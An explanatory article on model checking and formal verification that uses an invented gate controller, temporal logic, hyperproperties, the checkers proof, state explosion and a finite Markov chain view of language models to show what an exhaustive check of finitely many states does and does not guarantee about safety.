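# What a finite and fully enumerated state space does and does not guarantee about AI behavior

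## Finite state spaces, complete lists and the argument from them to safety

A system has a finite state space when it can be in only finitely many conditions, or states. Traffic lights, lift controllers and digital computers with a fixed amount of memory all have finite state spaces. Strictly speaking, so does a language model running on such a computer, though nobody could list its states. For a small system, engineers can list every state and every step from one state to the next, and a program can search the whole list for errors. This automatic search is called model checking. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) traces it to work in the early 1980s by Clarke and Emerson and, independently, by Queille and Sifakis, and reports its use on chips, communication protocols and spacecraft control software.

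Examining every state that an AI system or a controller can be in, and finding no bad one, does not prove that the system can do no harm. The list covers only the system's own states, while harm happens to people and things outside the system, which are not on the list. Parts of the argument from a complete list to safety are still as certain as arithmetic.

### States, controllers and environments

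A state is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it will do next. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, and a transition is a change from one state to another. Katoen (2019) gives three examples in *Model Checking*, a lecture course at RWTH Aachen. The state of a traffic light is its current colour. The state of a running program is the value of every variable and the point that execution has reached. The state of a circuit is the contents of its registers (small memory cells) and the bits arriving at its inputs.

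A model in Katoen's sense consists of states, one or more starting states, a set of actions, and transitions, which record which action leads from which state to which. A run begins in a starting state and follows transitions for as long as any are available. Several transitions may leave the same state, and the model does not specify which of them occurs. Modellers use this nondeterminism to represent whatever they cannot predict, such as whether somebody will press a button. A state is reachable if at least one run passes through it. Many state spaces contain unreachable states, and a bad state among them does no harm as long as the model is correct.

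The controller is the part that reads inputs, changes its internal state and issues outputs. It may be a relay box or an AI program. Its environment is everything outside it that its outputs affect or its inputs come from. For a thermostat, this means the heater, the room, the weather and whoever opens the window. The controller and its environment form a closed loop, in which each responds to the other.

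### A gate with sixteen cases

An invented example, a motorized gate that slides across a driveway, illustrates these terms. The gate's controller has four internal modes (closed, opening, open and closing) and starts in closed. It has two inputs: a light beam across the gap, which reads clear or blocked, and a button, which reads pressed or not pressed. It can send the motor one of three signals: drive open, drive shut or stop.

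Every two seconds the controller takes both readings, finds the matching row in the table below, sends the signal in that row for the next two seconds and enters the mode in the last column. The gate takes four seconds to open or close fully, so it should be halfway whenever the controller takes a reading in opening or closing mode. The controller has no sensor for the gate's position.

| Case | Mode | Beam | Button | Signal to motor | Next mode |
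|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | clear | not pressed | stop | closed |
| 2 | closed | clear | pressed | drive open | opening |
| 3 | closed | blocked | not pressed | stop | closed |
| 4 | closed | blocked | pressed | drive open | opening |
| 5 | opening | clear | not pressed | drive open | open |
| 6 | opening | clear | pressed | drive open | open |
| 7 | opening | blocked | not pressed | drive open | open |
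| 8 | opening | blocked | pressed | drive open | open |
| 9 | open | clear | not pressed | stop | open |
| 10 | open | clear | pressed | drive shut | closing |
| 11 | open | blocked | not pressed | stop | open |
| 12 | open | blocked | pressed | stop | open |
| 13 | closing | clear | not pressed | drive shut | closed |
| 14 | closing | clear | pressed | drive open | open |
| 15 | closing | blocked | not pressed | drive open | open |
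| 16 | closing | blocked | pressed | drive open | open |

The controller has four modes, and the beam and button have two possible readings each, so there are sixteen cases, each with its own row. Katoen counts a circuit's input bits as part of its state, which gives the controller sixteen states rather than the four it has by memory alone. All four modes are reachable. A press takes the controller from closed to opening, and the next step always takes it to open. A second press with a clear beam takes it to closing, and from there it returns to closed.

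Anyone can check this table by eye. The controller sends the "drive shut" signal only in cases 10 and 13, and the beam reads clear in both. The controller therefore never sends "drive shut" when the beam reads blocked.

### The claim C‖E ⊨ φ

Verification has a compact way of writing its central claim:

C‖E ⊨ φ

The formula C ∥ E ⊨ φ means that controller C, run together with environment model E, has property φ. For the gate, C is the sixteen rows. E is a second model that receives the controller's signals and supplies the controller's readings, and the double bar joins the two into a closed loop. φ (phi) stands for a property, a precise statement about behavior that is either true or false of a model. The set of properties that a system must have is its specification. The sign ⊨ means that every run of C and E together satisfies φ. A single run that violates φ makes the claim false, and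 engineers call such a run a counterexample.

Notation varies between papers. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) starts with M ⊨ P, where M might be a program and P the property that it never gets stuck, and then adds E to make the assumptions about the environment explicit. If M is a control system, E is the model that closes the control loop. If M is a self-driving car, E has to cover traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) likewise describes a verifier that takes a system, an environment and a property as inputs and answers yes or no. A yes therefore applies to the three inputs together, and may no longer hold if any of them changes.

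The gate example shows how much can depend on E. The gate can be shut, halfway open or fully open, which with four modes gives twelve combinations. Suppose first that every drive signal moves the gate by half its travel, unless it is already at the end, and that the beam and button can give any reading at any time. The closed loop then reaches only four of the twelve combinations, and one can prove that the gate is fully open whenever the controller takes a reading in mode open. Now suppose that the controller's table stays the same but the gate can stick for an interval, perhaps because of a stone in the rail. All twelve combinations become reachable, including mode closed with the gate fully open, and the property no longer holds.

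In both versions E is permissive about the beam and the button. Seshia and colleagues say that modellers commonly let the environment do more than the real one can in the established uses of verification. This is useful because a property that holds on every run under a permissive E also holds under any narrower one.

### Outputs and effects

A guarantee about outputs is a proof about which signals the controller can issue, whatever the environment does. For example, the gate controller never issues the "drive shut" signal in response to a "blocked" reading. This holds even with ice on the rail, a dead motor, or tape over the beam sensor, because the guarantee concerns only how signals depend on readings, and the table fully specifies that.

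A guarantee about effects is a proof about what happens in the environment, so it needs a model of that environment. One example is "The gate never closes on a person." This claim can't be stated in either version of E above, because neither includes people. Deriving it from the guarantee about outputs would require assuming that a person in the gap interrupts the beam (a toddler may fit underneath), that the sensor then reads blocked, that the motor responds correctly to its signal, and that nobody steps into the gap between two readings. The last assumption can easily fail. In case 13, the beam reads clear and the motor drives the gate shut for two seconds. Someone who steps into the gap half a second later is in the path of the closing gate, even though the controller has followed its table exactly.

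Verification theory defines exactly what a guarantee requires of a component's surroundings. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers open components, which interact with other components or the outside world through an interface. It defines the weakest assumption for a given property as a description of exactly the contexts in which the component is certain to have that property. The weakest assumption for the gate's guarantee about outputs excludes no environment. For a guarantee about effects, it is a list of conditions on motors, sensors and people, and someone has to find out whether those conditions are true.

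### Finite, listable, listed, understood

People who say that a system's states are "all known" may mean any of four things. The first is that the system has finitely many states. The second is that its states can be listed in principle, which also requires someone to have the rules that generate them. A sealed controller, for example, has a finite memory even if its buyer has no way to learn what the memory does. The third is that someone has made the list. The fourth is that someone understands the system well enough to explain and predict its behavior.

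Chess endgames show that a state space can be finite, listable and even counted although nobody has listed it. A fixed number of pieces allows finitely many positions, and the rules of chess generate all of them. In August 2018, revoof's post *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, on the chess site Lichess, announced the full list for seven pieces, which has 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, each with its outcome under perfect play. For eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions. Lichess' 2025 post *Op1* reports that Kirill Krykov counted them exactly, but the list announced in that post covers only 1.3 percent of them, and Lichess described full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

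Listing the seven-piece chess positions has not made them intelligible. In one of them, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (single turns by one player) before White makes a winning capture. The tables supply a correct move at every turn, but they store outcomes and distances without reasons, so a player could follow them to the end without being able to explain any of the moves.

Enumeration can find errors that are easy to miss even in programs a reader understands. Baier and Katoen describe three tiny concurrent programs that share a number x. The first adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third sets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. Every line is easy to follow, and x seems certain to stay between 0 and 200 if it starts there. But suppose x is 200 and the second program checks that it is above 0. Before the second program can subtract,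 the third resets x to 0. The second then subtracts 1, which makes x −1. A search through all possible orders of events would include this one.

The gate controller's state space is finite and fully listed, and the list is easy to understand because it has only sixteen short rows. The controller is therefore a favorable case for arguing from a complete list to safety.

### The argument in five premises

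Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The controller has finitely many states.
2. Someone has listed all of them.
3. What holds of the list holds of the real device.
4. The environment behaves as the check assumed.
5. The checked property rules out harm.

Therefore the device does no harm.

Here, "checked" means that the property was found to hold. On this reading the argument is valid, so if all five premises are true, the conclusion is too. Premises 1 and 2 ensure that the check missed no state of the controller, so C‖E ⊨ φ is true of the models. By premise 3 the result also holds for the physical controller, and by premise 4 it holds in the real environment. The real closed loop therefore has property φ, and by premise 5 nothing with that property does harm. Whether the argument establishes its conclusion depends on whether the premises are true.

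Premise 1 is strictly redundant, because a completed list is finite. It is still worth stating separately because people sometimes cite finiteness alone as a reason for confidence, and without a list it supports very little.

A glance at the gate's table settles premises 1 and 2 but none of the others. Premise 3 requires that the chip in the box on the gatepost runs these sixteen rows and that nobody has swapped two wires. Baier and Katoen make the general point that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". Premise 4 concerns the stone, the toddler and the two seconds between readings. A gate's surroundings are simple enough that a careful engineer might model them well, but *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that in some settings it may be impossible to provide a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment. Wing adds that the verifier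 has to assume that both E and P are correct, though a failed check may lead engineers to revise them.

Premise 5 concerns the choice of property. For Baier and Katoen, correctness is always relative to a specification, and a model checker examines only the stated requirements. The property established for the gate concerns driving shut. In cases 7, 8, 15 and 16, the controller outputs drive open when the reading is blocked, as its designer intended, and an opening gate can crush a hand between its trailing edge and the post. The property does not rule out that injury, even if the first four premises are all true.

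A device can be safe even if a premise of the argument is false. A gate with a badly modelled environment may run for thirty years without hurting anyone because the motor is weak or few people use the driveway. In that case, the complete list did not keep people safe, and the argument gives no reason to expect the next gate to be safe too.

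## What an exhaustive check of a finite model proves

Mathematics can settle only premises 1 and 2 of the argument. When the controller C and the environment model E both have finitely many states, a program can decide whether together they satisfy the property φ (C ∥ E ⊨ φ). A positive result covers every run of the model, however long.

### Reachability search

Many properties amount to a ban on certain states. To check such a property, a model checker finds the reachable states and checks whether any are banned. It keeps a visited set of every state found so far and a queue of states whose successors (the states one transition away) it has not yet computed.

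1. Put every starting state in the visited set and in the queue.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue. If it is banned, stop and report an error.
3. Find its successors. Add each one that is not yet in the visited set to both the set and the queue.
4. If the queue is empty, stop: no reachable state is banned. Otherwise go back to step 2.

On a finite model this search must end. Each state joins the queue at most once, when it is first found, so a search of n states empties the queue after at most n rounds. Programs with unlimited memory have no such bound, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can settle the question for all of them.

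The search also finds every reachable state. The visited set contains every starting state, and by the time the queue is empty, the search has added every successor of every state in the set. A run begins in a starting state and moves from each state to one of its successors, so every state it reaches is in the set.

For the gate, a state is one of the sixteen cases in the table. The controller starts in closed mode and the beam and button can give any reading, so cases 1 to 4 are all starting states. At each step, the table determines the next mode and the beam and button can again give any reading, so every case has four successors.

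| Case taken from the queue | Next mode | Cases added | Cases visited so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | closed | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 1 | closed | none | 4 |
| 2 | opening | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |
| 3 | closed | none | 8 |
| 4 | opening | none | 8 |
| 5 | open | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 12 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | open | none | 12 |
| 10 | closing | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 16 |
| 11, 12 | open | none | 16 |
| 13 | closed | none | 16 |
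| 14, 15, 16 | open | none | 16 |

A case is banned if the beam reads blocked and the signal is "drive shut". No row of the gate's table meets both conditions, so the search ends without finding a banned case, and the controller never drives the gate shut while the beam reads blocked.

All sixteen cases are reachable here, so the search only confirms what a careful reader could see. The search reveals more when the model includes the gate's position. If the gate always moves as commanded, the search finds that only four of the twelve combinations of mode and position are reachable, which nobody could determine from the controller's table alone. Daszczuk, Mieścicki and colleagues (2017), in *System level specification and verification using Concurrent State Machines and COSMA environment*, ran the same kind of search on traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. Their controller has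 four states and its two timers have three each, so there are 36 combinations, of which 13 are reachable.

The finished visited set is itself a proof, so nobody has to trust the program that ran the search. Another person or program only needs to confirm that the set contains every starting state, that no transition leads out of it, and that it contains no banned state.

Search time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, as Vardi notes in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*. The practical problem is state explosion, in which the model's size can multiply with every component added.

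### A broken row and its counterexample

Suppose someone types "drive shut" instead of "drive open" in row 15 of the table, where the mode is closing, the beam reads blocked and nobody is pressing the button. The search runs as before until it takes case 15 from the queue, finds that it is banned and stops.

To explain the error, the program needs to have noted, for each case, the case from which it first got there. It reached 15 from 10, 10 from 5 and 5 from 2. Read forwards, this is a run:

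| Time | Case | Readings | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2 | clear, pressed | starts to open the gate |
| 2 seconds | 5 | clear, not pressed | finishes opening it |
| 4 seconds | 10 | clear, pressed | starts to shut it |
| 6 seconds | 15 | blocked, not pressed | keeps driving it shut |

This run is the counterexample, and no shorter run reaches the error, because the queue makes the search visit states in order of their distance from the start. An engineer can replay these four readings on the real gate and watch it fail.

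Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a counterexample that led engineers to change the software of Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge. Alice had to obey emergency commands from the competition's organisers to pause, run or shut down permanently. The team modelled the software that handled these commands in Spin, a model checker, and found that an early version did not always change state when a command arrived. The software read the current command only at the start of each cycle, so if the organisers sent "pause" in the middle of a cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, it missed the pause and Alice did not stop. The team changed the program to store commands in a queue and handle them one by one.

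### Requirements about what happens later

Some requirements concern the order of events, or events that must happen at some point, and no list of banned states expresses them directly. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. The two used here are □, "always from now on", and ◇, "now or at some later time". Three requirements for the gate controller look like this:

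- □¬(blocked ∧ drive shut): the controller never drives the gate shut while the beam reads blocked.
- □((closed ∧ pressed) → ◇ drive open): a press in mode closed always leads to a drive open signal, sooner or later.
- □◇ closed: the controller returns to mode closed again and again, for ever.

The search proved that the ban on driving shut holds. The requirement about presses also holds, because cases 2 and 4 send "drive open" at once. Checking the requirement to keep returning to closed needs a method that can handle infinite runs.

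A model checker begins by negating the formula. The negation of □◇ closed is ◇□¬ closed, which means that from some moment on, the mode is never closed. Any run of the gate that satisfies this negation is a counterexample.

Next, the checker turns the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that recognises such runs. This one reads a run of the gate one case at a time and has two states, "waiting" and "committed". While waiting, it can read any case, and it may switch to committed at any case whose mode is not closed. Once committed, it can read only cases whose mode is not closed, and it gets stuck if it reaches a closed one. Committed is its accepting state, and the automaton accepts a run if there is some way to read the whole run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi pictures a green light that is on in accepting states and must come on infinitely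 many times.

The checker then forms the product, a model in which each state pairs a gate case with an automaton state. The product can take a step when the gate can take it and the automaton can read the result. Sixteen cases and two automaton states give at most 32 pairs. The checker searches these for a reachable pair that contains an accepting state and lies on a cycle.

Looking for a cycle is enough because the product has only finitely many pairs. An infinite run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the stretch between those two visits is a cycle. Conversely, if a reachable accepting pair lies on a cycle, a run can reach it and then repeat the cycle forever. So if any infinite run violates the property, there is one that can be described finitely, as a path followed by a loop.

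The gate fails this check. Case 9 (open, clear, not pressed) can follow itself, so the model allows the run 2, 5, 9, 9, 9, ..., in which somebody opens the gate and nobody presses the button again.

The requirement still fails if a designer weakens it to □◇ pressed → □◇ closed, on the grounds that a gate can hardly be expected to shut if nobody presses the button. The weaker version requires only that if people keep pressing the button, the mode keeps returning to closed. But in case 10 (open, clear, pressed) the controller starts to shut the gate, and in case 14 (closing, clear, pressed) it opens it again, so the two cases form a loop. If someone holds the button down, the gate will keep starting to close and reopening until they let go. Few readers would notice this loop in the table, even though every entry is easy to read.

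Wongpiromsarn and colleagues work through the example of a light that alternates between red and green and must be green infinitely often. Of the four pairs in the product, two contain no accepting state, one lies on no cycle and one is unreachable, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

The time needed to check a formula can grow exponentially with its length. The automaton for a formula of length |φ| can have 2^O(|φ|) states, so its product with a model of |S| states can have |S| × 2^O(|φ|) states. The search takes time proportional to the size of the product. Vardi reports that people in the field consider this growth reasonable because specifications are usually short.

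### Safety and liveness

The ban on driving shut and the demand to keep returning to closed fail in different ways. A single moment is enough to break the ban. No single moment can break the demand, because the gate might still close later. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport named the two kinds of property safety and liveness. Informally, a safety property says that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the exact definitions, which go back to Lamport and to Alpern and Schneider:

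- P is a safety property if every infinite run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- P is a liveness property if every finite run, whatever has happened in it, has some infinite continuation that satisfies P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

If all sixteen signals in the gate's table were replaced with stop, the controller would never move the gate. It would still have the safety property, because it would never drive the gate shut while the beam reads blocked. But it would lack the liveness property that a press in mode closed eventually leads to a drive open signal. Checking only for bad events would not detect this failure.

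The newsletter Computer Things goes further and says that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. That is true of properties that only forbid actions, but not of deadlines. "The gate is fully open within ten seconds of a press" is a safety property by the exact definition, because nothing can repair the failure once ten seconds have passed, and the motionless gate violates it. People often want a deadline anyway, since a gate that opens a century after the press still satisfies "eventually".

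"Safety" also has a narrower meaning as a technical term than in everyday use. A safety property is one that a finite run can refute, whether or not it concerns anyone's safety. For example, "The gate never opens on a Sunday" is a safety property, but "A person trapped by the gate is eventually released" is a liveness property, because no finite run can refute it.

### Secrets and other properties that compare runs

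Suppose the gate's controller also stores whether the family is away, and a lamp on the gatepost faces the street. The owners do not want the lamp to give any hint of whether they are home. In one run, the family is away, somebody presses the button and the lamp flashes. This run is harmless if the lamp also flashes at a press when the family is home. Otherwise, a burglar can infer from the flash that the family is away. Examining that run alone is not enough to determine whether it is harmless.

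Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has it if the system's full set of runs is one of those sets. Their main example is confidentiality. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs, where one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

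The requirement on the lamp is a form of what researchers call observational determinism: any two runs that start out the same to an outsider must go on looking the same. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it in HyperLTL, a version of temporal logic that can mention several runs at once:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → □(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the input that outsiders may know and o is the output that they see.

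A pair of runs can violate this requirement, and a model checker can search pairs. It combines two copies of the controller with a monitor that raises an alarm if their visible outputs differ. For the gate, both copies receive the same beam and button readings, but each has its own record of whether the family is away. Each copy has four modes and two possible records, which makes 8 combinations. There are four combinations of readings, so the pair has at most 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 states. The ordinary search then determines whether a state with an alarm is reachable. A counterexample is a pair of runs with the same button presses but different lamp outputs.

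Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works whenever some fixed number k of runs is always enough to expose a violation. The hyperproperty then holds of a system exactly when a certain ordinary safety property holds of k copies of the system running side by side. The theorem doesn't cover all hyperproperties. One exception is the rule that a system which splits a secret into pieces must never output all of them over all its runs. The secret can have any number of pieces, so no fixed number of copies is enough. Other exceptions require that for every run another run exists, such as one that looks the same from outside but has different secret inputs. Finkbeiner reports that all HyperLTL formulas are still decidable on finite models, but that each switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run" makes the check exponentially harder.

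A proof that a permissive model has an ordinary property carries over to any narrower model, but a proof of a hyperproperty may not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system does not leak it. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the model allows, yet it leaks the secret every time. The rule still holds for hyperproperties that a finite set of finite runs can refute, including the one about the lamp. For the rest, engineers have to check the system as built, with its open choices settled.

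### Every input sequence, of any length

The gate's controller takes a reading every two seconds, and each reading has four possible values. A minute of operation has 30 readings, so there are 4^30 possible input sequences, about 1.2 × 10^18. A tester who tried a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years to finish. The search covered only 64 transitions, four from each of sixteen cases, but its result holds for input sequences of any length.

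An exhaustive search can rule out errors that testing cannot, because the searcher knows every state. Even after ten thousand successful presses, a tester who sees only the gate's outputs cannot rule out a hidden counter that makes the controller misbehave at the twenty-thousandth. The complete table rules it out, because a controller with only these sixteen rows has no state in which to keep such a count. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues likewise point out that testing and simulation can find design errors in autonomous vehicles but cannot establish that none remain. Daszczuk and colleagues add that many errors in systems with several interacting parts depend on rare coincidences, which testers seldom hit. An exhaustive search checks these coincidences along with every other transition.

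The result holds no matter how likely each input is, even if an opponent who has studied the table chooses every press and every blocked beam to try to break the property. Test results usually don't give this assurance, because testers try only the inputs they think of or expect.

### Checkers

A game is a good example of a guarantee of this strength for an AI system, because the rules define the environment completely. Vardi describes a program that responds to its environment as a player in a game against that environment, and a correct program as a winning strategy. In checkers (draughts on an eight-by-eight board), the game is literal. C is the program, E is an opponent who may make any legal move, and φ is the property that the program never loses.

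*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The proof contains an explicit strategy that a program can follow to get at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. The work grew out of Chinook, a program they began in 1989 to challenge the human world champion.

The team examined less than a millionth of the roughly 5 × 10^20 positions in checkers. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 3.9 × 10^13 in all. They also searched roughly 10^14 more positions forwards from the start, until each line of play that mattered reached a position with a known outcome. This was enough because a strategy has to answer every move the opponent might make but needs only one good move of its own in each position, so whole regions of the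 game never come up.

The price of the saving is that checkers is only weakly solved. A game is weakly solved when people know both the result of perfect play from the start and a strategy that achieves it. It is strongly solved when they know the result for every position that can arise. For checkers, that would have meant a table with 5 × 10^20 entries, which was impractical in 2007. (The team's ten-piece database is a strong solution of the end of the game, as the seven-piece tables are for chess.)

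A player who follows the proved strategy from the first move cannot lose. The proof does not guarantee a best move for an arbitrary position in the middle of a game. If the opponent blunders, the stored proof also may not show how to win, because proving a draw did not require that information.

The guarantee also depends on a very long computation. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency and had some of them independently verified. They add that a wrong value forty half-moves from the start would be extremely unlikely to change the overall result. This probabilistic argument supports confidence in the calculation but is not part of the proof.

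A weak solution does not cover every tournament game. Tournament players consider the standard starting position dull, so they choose the first three half-moves of each game at random from roughly 300 possible openings. The proof needed only 19 of these, so a tournament game can begin in a position that the team had no reason to solve. When the University of Alberta (2007) announced the result, the team said it would continue until it had solved all the three-move openings.

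## Finite systems with too many states to list

Premise 2, that someone has listed every state, is true of the gate but of almost no computer. Checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, but a single kilobyte of memory, which holds 8,192 bits, has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466.

### State explosion

A system with n parts, each either on or off, has 2^n states, so each added part doubles the number. Ten parts give 1,024 states, and forty give about a trillion.

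The gate's controller has four modes, so a street with thirty independent gates has 4^30 combinations of modes. Each combination is a separate state, and a search has to visit every state it can reach. A single gate can also receive 4^30 different input sequences in a minute, but the search of that gate did not have to try them one by one.

Multiplying the parts' sizes gives only an upper bound on the number of reachable states. Many combinations may be unreachable, as with the farm-road traffic lights, but no general method of finding out how many are reachable is much easier than searching.

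Thirty copies of a sixteen-row table, 480 rows in all, describe thirty gates that have 4^30 combinations. *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2005) examines whether a program can work from such a short description without building every combination, for systems of k components that take their steps together. If the sizes of the components add up to n, the combined model can have on the order of n^k states. Deciding whether such a system can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. No known method for any PSPACE-complete problem avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers believe that none exists.

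The problem is this hard because components can simulate a computer. A system of k + 2 components that move together can represent a program with k cells of memory. One component per cell holds that cell's content, another holds the program's current instruction, and another holds the position of the cell being read. The combined system goes through the same steps as the program. A general shortcut for finding which states such systems reach would therefore also predict what any program with limited memory will do, without running it.

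Demri and colleagues also considered the weaker hope that the time grows steeply only with the number of components, k, and modestly with their size, n, as f(k) × n^c for some fixed exponent c. For thirty large components, that would be much faster than n^30. They found strong evidence against it for every problem they considered. For reachability, the evidence holds even if every component is deterministic and the components coordinate through only two signals.

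These results apply to the worst case, which engineers seldom build. Clarke, who helped invent model checking, gave a talk on his "27-year quest" to overcome state explosion. He called it inevitable in the worst case but reported considerable progress on the kinds of system that often occur in practice.

### Covering every state without a list

The argument that a system is safe because all its states have been listed and checked still works if the check covers every state without listing each one. Engineers have three main techniques for doing such a check with less computation.

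Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a formula. For a system with 300 switches, the formula "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or ... switch 300 is on" has only 300 terms but describes 2^300 − 1 states. Model checkers often store such sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are flow charts that test one bit at a time and share any parts that would otherwise repeat. The reachability search is mostly the same as before, but each round computes the successors of a whole set of states at once.

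The diagram can grow exponentially. To describe all the states in which two n-bit registers hold the same number, it needs about 3n nodes if it tests their bits alternately. If it tests the whole first register before the second, it needs more than 2^n nodes, because it must keep a separate branch for every value the first might hold. A better order solves the problem here, but Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf, in *The size of BDDs and other data structures*, proved that no representation can stay small for all models and formulas. Their theorem covers every data structure in which a program can look up a state in polynomial time, including any not yet invented, no matter how long the program spends preparing the data. The theorem assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, does not collapse, which complexity theorists consider very likely.

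Partial-order reduction saves work when the order of events makes no difference. If ten components each take one step and none affects another, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 states, but every order ends in the same state. A checker can follow one order, through eleven states. It must first establish that the steps are independent and that the property does not depend on the states it skips. The method saves little when components interact closely. In Baier and Katoen's example of three programs that share the number x, the error occurs only in certain orders, so a checker that skipped those orders would miss it.

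Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one, in which each state stands for a group of original states. One group leads to another if at least one state in the first leads to a state in the second. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) defines model checking to cover systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions.

Suppose the gate's controller also counts button presses, up to 999,999, and no longer starts to shut the gate once the count reaches 20,000. It now has 16 million states. To prove that it never drives the gate shut while the beam reads blocked, a checker can ignore the count, which leaves sixteen groups of states, one for each row of the old table. This abstract model can do everything the real controller can do, and more, so the proof also holds for the real controller.

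If the checker ignores the count, it cannot verify the requirement that the controller never starts to shut the gate at a count of 20,000 or more. With sixteen groups, it reports a counterexample that runs through cases 2, 5 and 10. It then replays this run on the full model, where only two presses have occurred, and finds that the counterexample was a false alarm. So it splits every group in two, one for counts below 20,000 and one for the rest, and searches again. With 32 groups, the requirement holds. This loop of searching, replaying and splitting is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

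The loop must end on a finite model, because there are only finitely many ways to split the groups. But it might not end until each group contains a single state, and the grouped model is then as large as the original.

### A language model as a finite Markov chain

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It has a fixed vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens, the most it can take into account at once. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved that every such model is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. In a Markov chain, the current state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's internal design, but it does not cover a model that also writes to an external memory. The proof has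 four steps.

1. Take as states all sequences of 1 to K tokens. There are T + T^2 + ... + T^K of them, which equals T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1), or roughly T^K.
2. After training, the network's weights are fixed. For any sequence, the network computes a probability for each of the T tokens, and the same sequence always gives the same probabilities.
3. The program draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it. If the sequence already has K tokens, the oldest one drops out. The result is again a sequence of at most K tokens, and therefore a state.
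4. The probabilities depend only on the current sequence, because text that has left the window has no further influence. This is the defining property of a Markov chain.

The chain's transition matrix is a table with one row and one column for every state. Each cell contains the probability of going from the row's state to the column's state. When the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of token is) is above zero, every row has exactly T nonzero cells, one for each possible next token. This is because the network computes the token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero. The share of cells that are nonzero is T divided by the number of states, which equals (T − 1)/(T^K − 1).

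Zekri and colleagues extracted the whole matrix for a tiny network with T = 2 and K = 3, whose only tokens are 0 and 1. They trained it on a string of 40 digits, where each digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so they could give the network every possible prompt and record its probabilities.

| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Digit required by the rule |
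|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 01 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | – |
| 00 | 000 | 001 | – |
| 01 | 010 | 011 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 101 | – |
| 11 | 110 | 111 | – |
| 000 | 000 | 001 | 0 |
| 001 | 010 | 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 | 0 |
| 100 | 000 | 001 | 1 |
| 101 | 010 | 011 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 | 1 |

The table gives the position of every nonzero cell in the matrix. Of the 196 cells, 28 are nonzero, or one in seven, as the formula predicts. The two probabilities in each row add up to 1, and training determines how that total is split between them.

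A complete matrix is useful even for a network this small. A string that obeys the rule exactly must stay in one of four loops: 000 forever, 111 forever, 010 and 101 in alternation, or 001, 011, 110 and 100 in turn. A training string of this kind therefore contains at most four of the eight full-length states. The matrix shows what the network does in the rest, which studying the training data would not reveal.

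For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Zekri and colleagues estimate that the matrix has about 10^9632 nonzero cells. The number of states is smaller by a factor of T, about 10^9628. They compare the matrix with the model's 5 × 10^11 training tokens, which amount to a negligible fraction of its size.

Newer models have far more states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4's vocabulary as about 10^5 tokens, and by 2025 several companies offered models with windows of a million tokens. With T = 10^5 and K = 10^6, there are about (10^5)^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, states. Printing that number at 2,500 digits to a page would take 2,000 pages.

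Zekri and colleagues still use the fact that the chain is finite to prove that, if the model runs for long enough, the probability of being in any given state settles to a value that does not depend on the prompt. After n tokens, the probability differs from that value by at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length state to another in exactly K steps. The tiny network settled within 300 steps at temperature 1 and within 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million.

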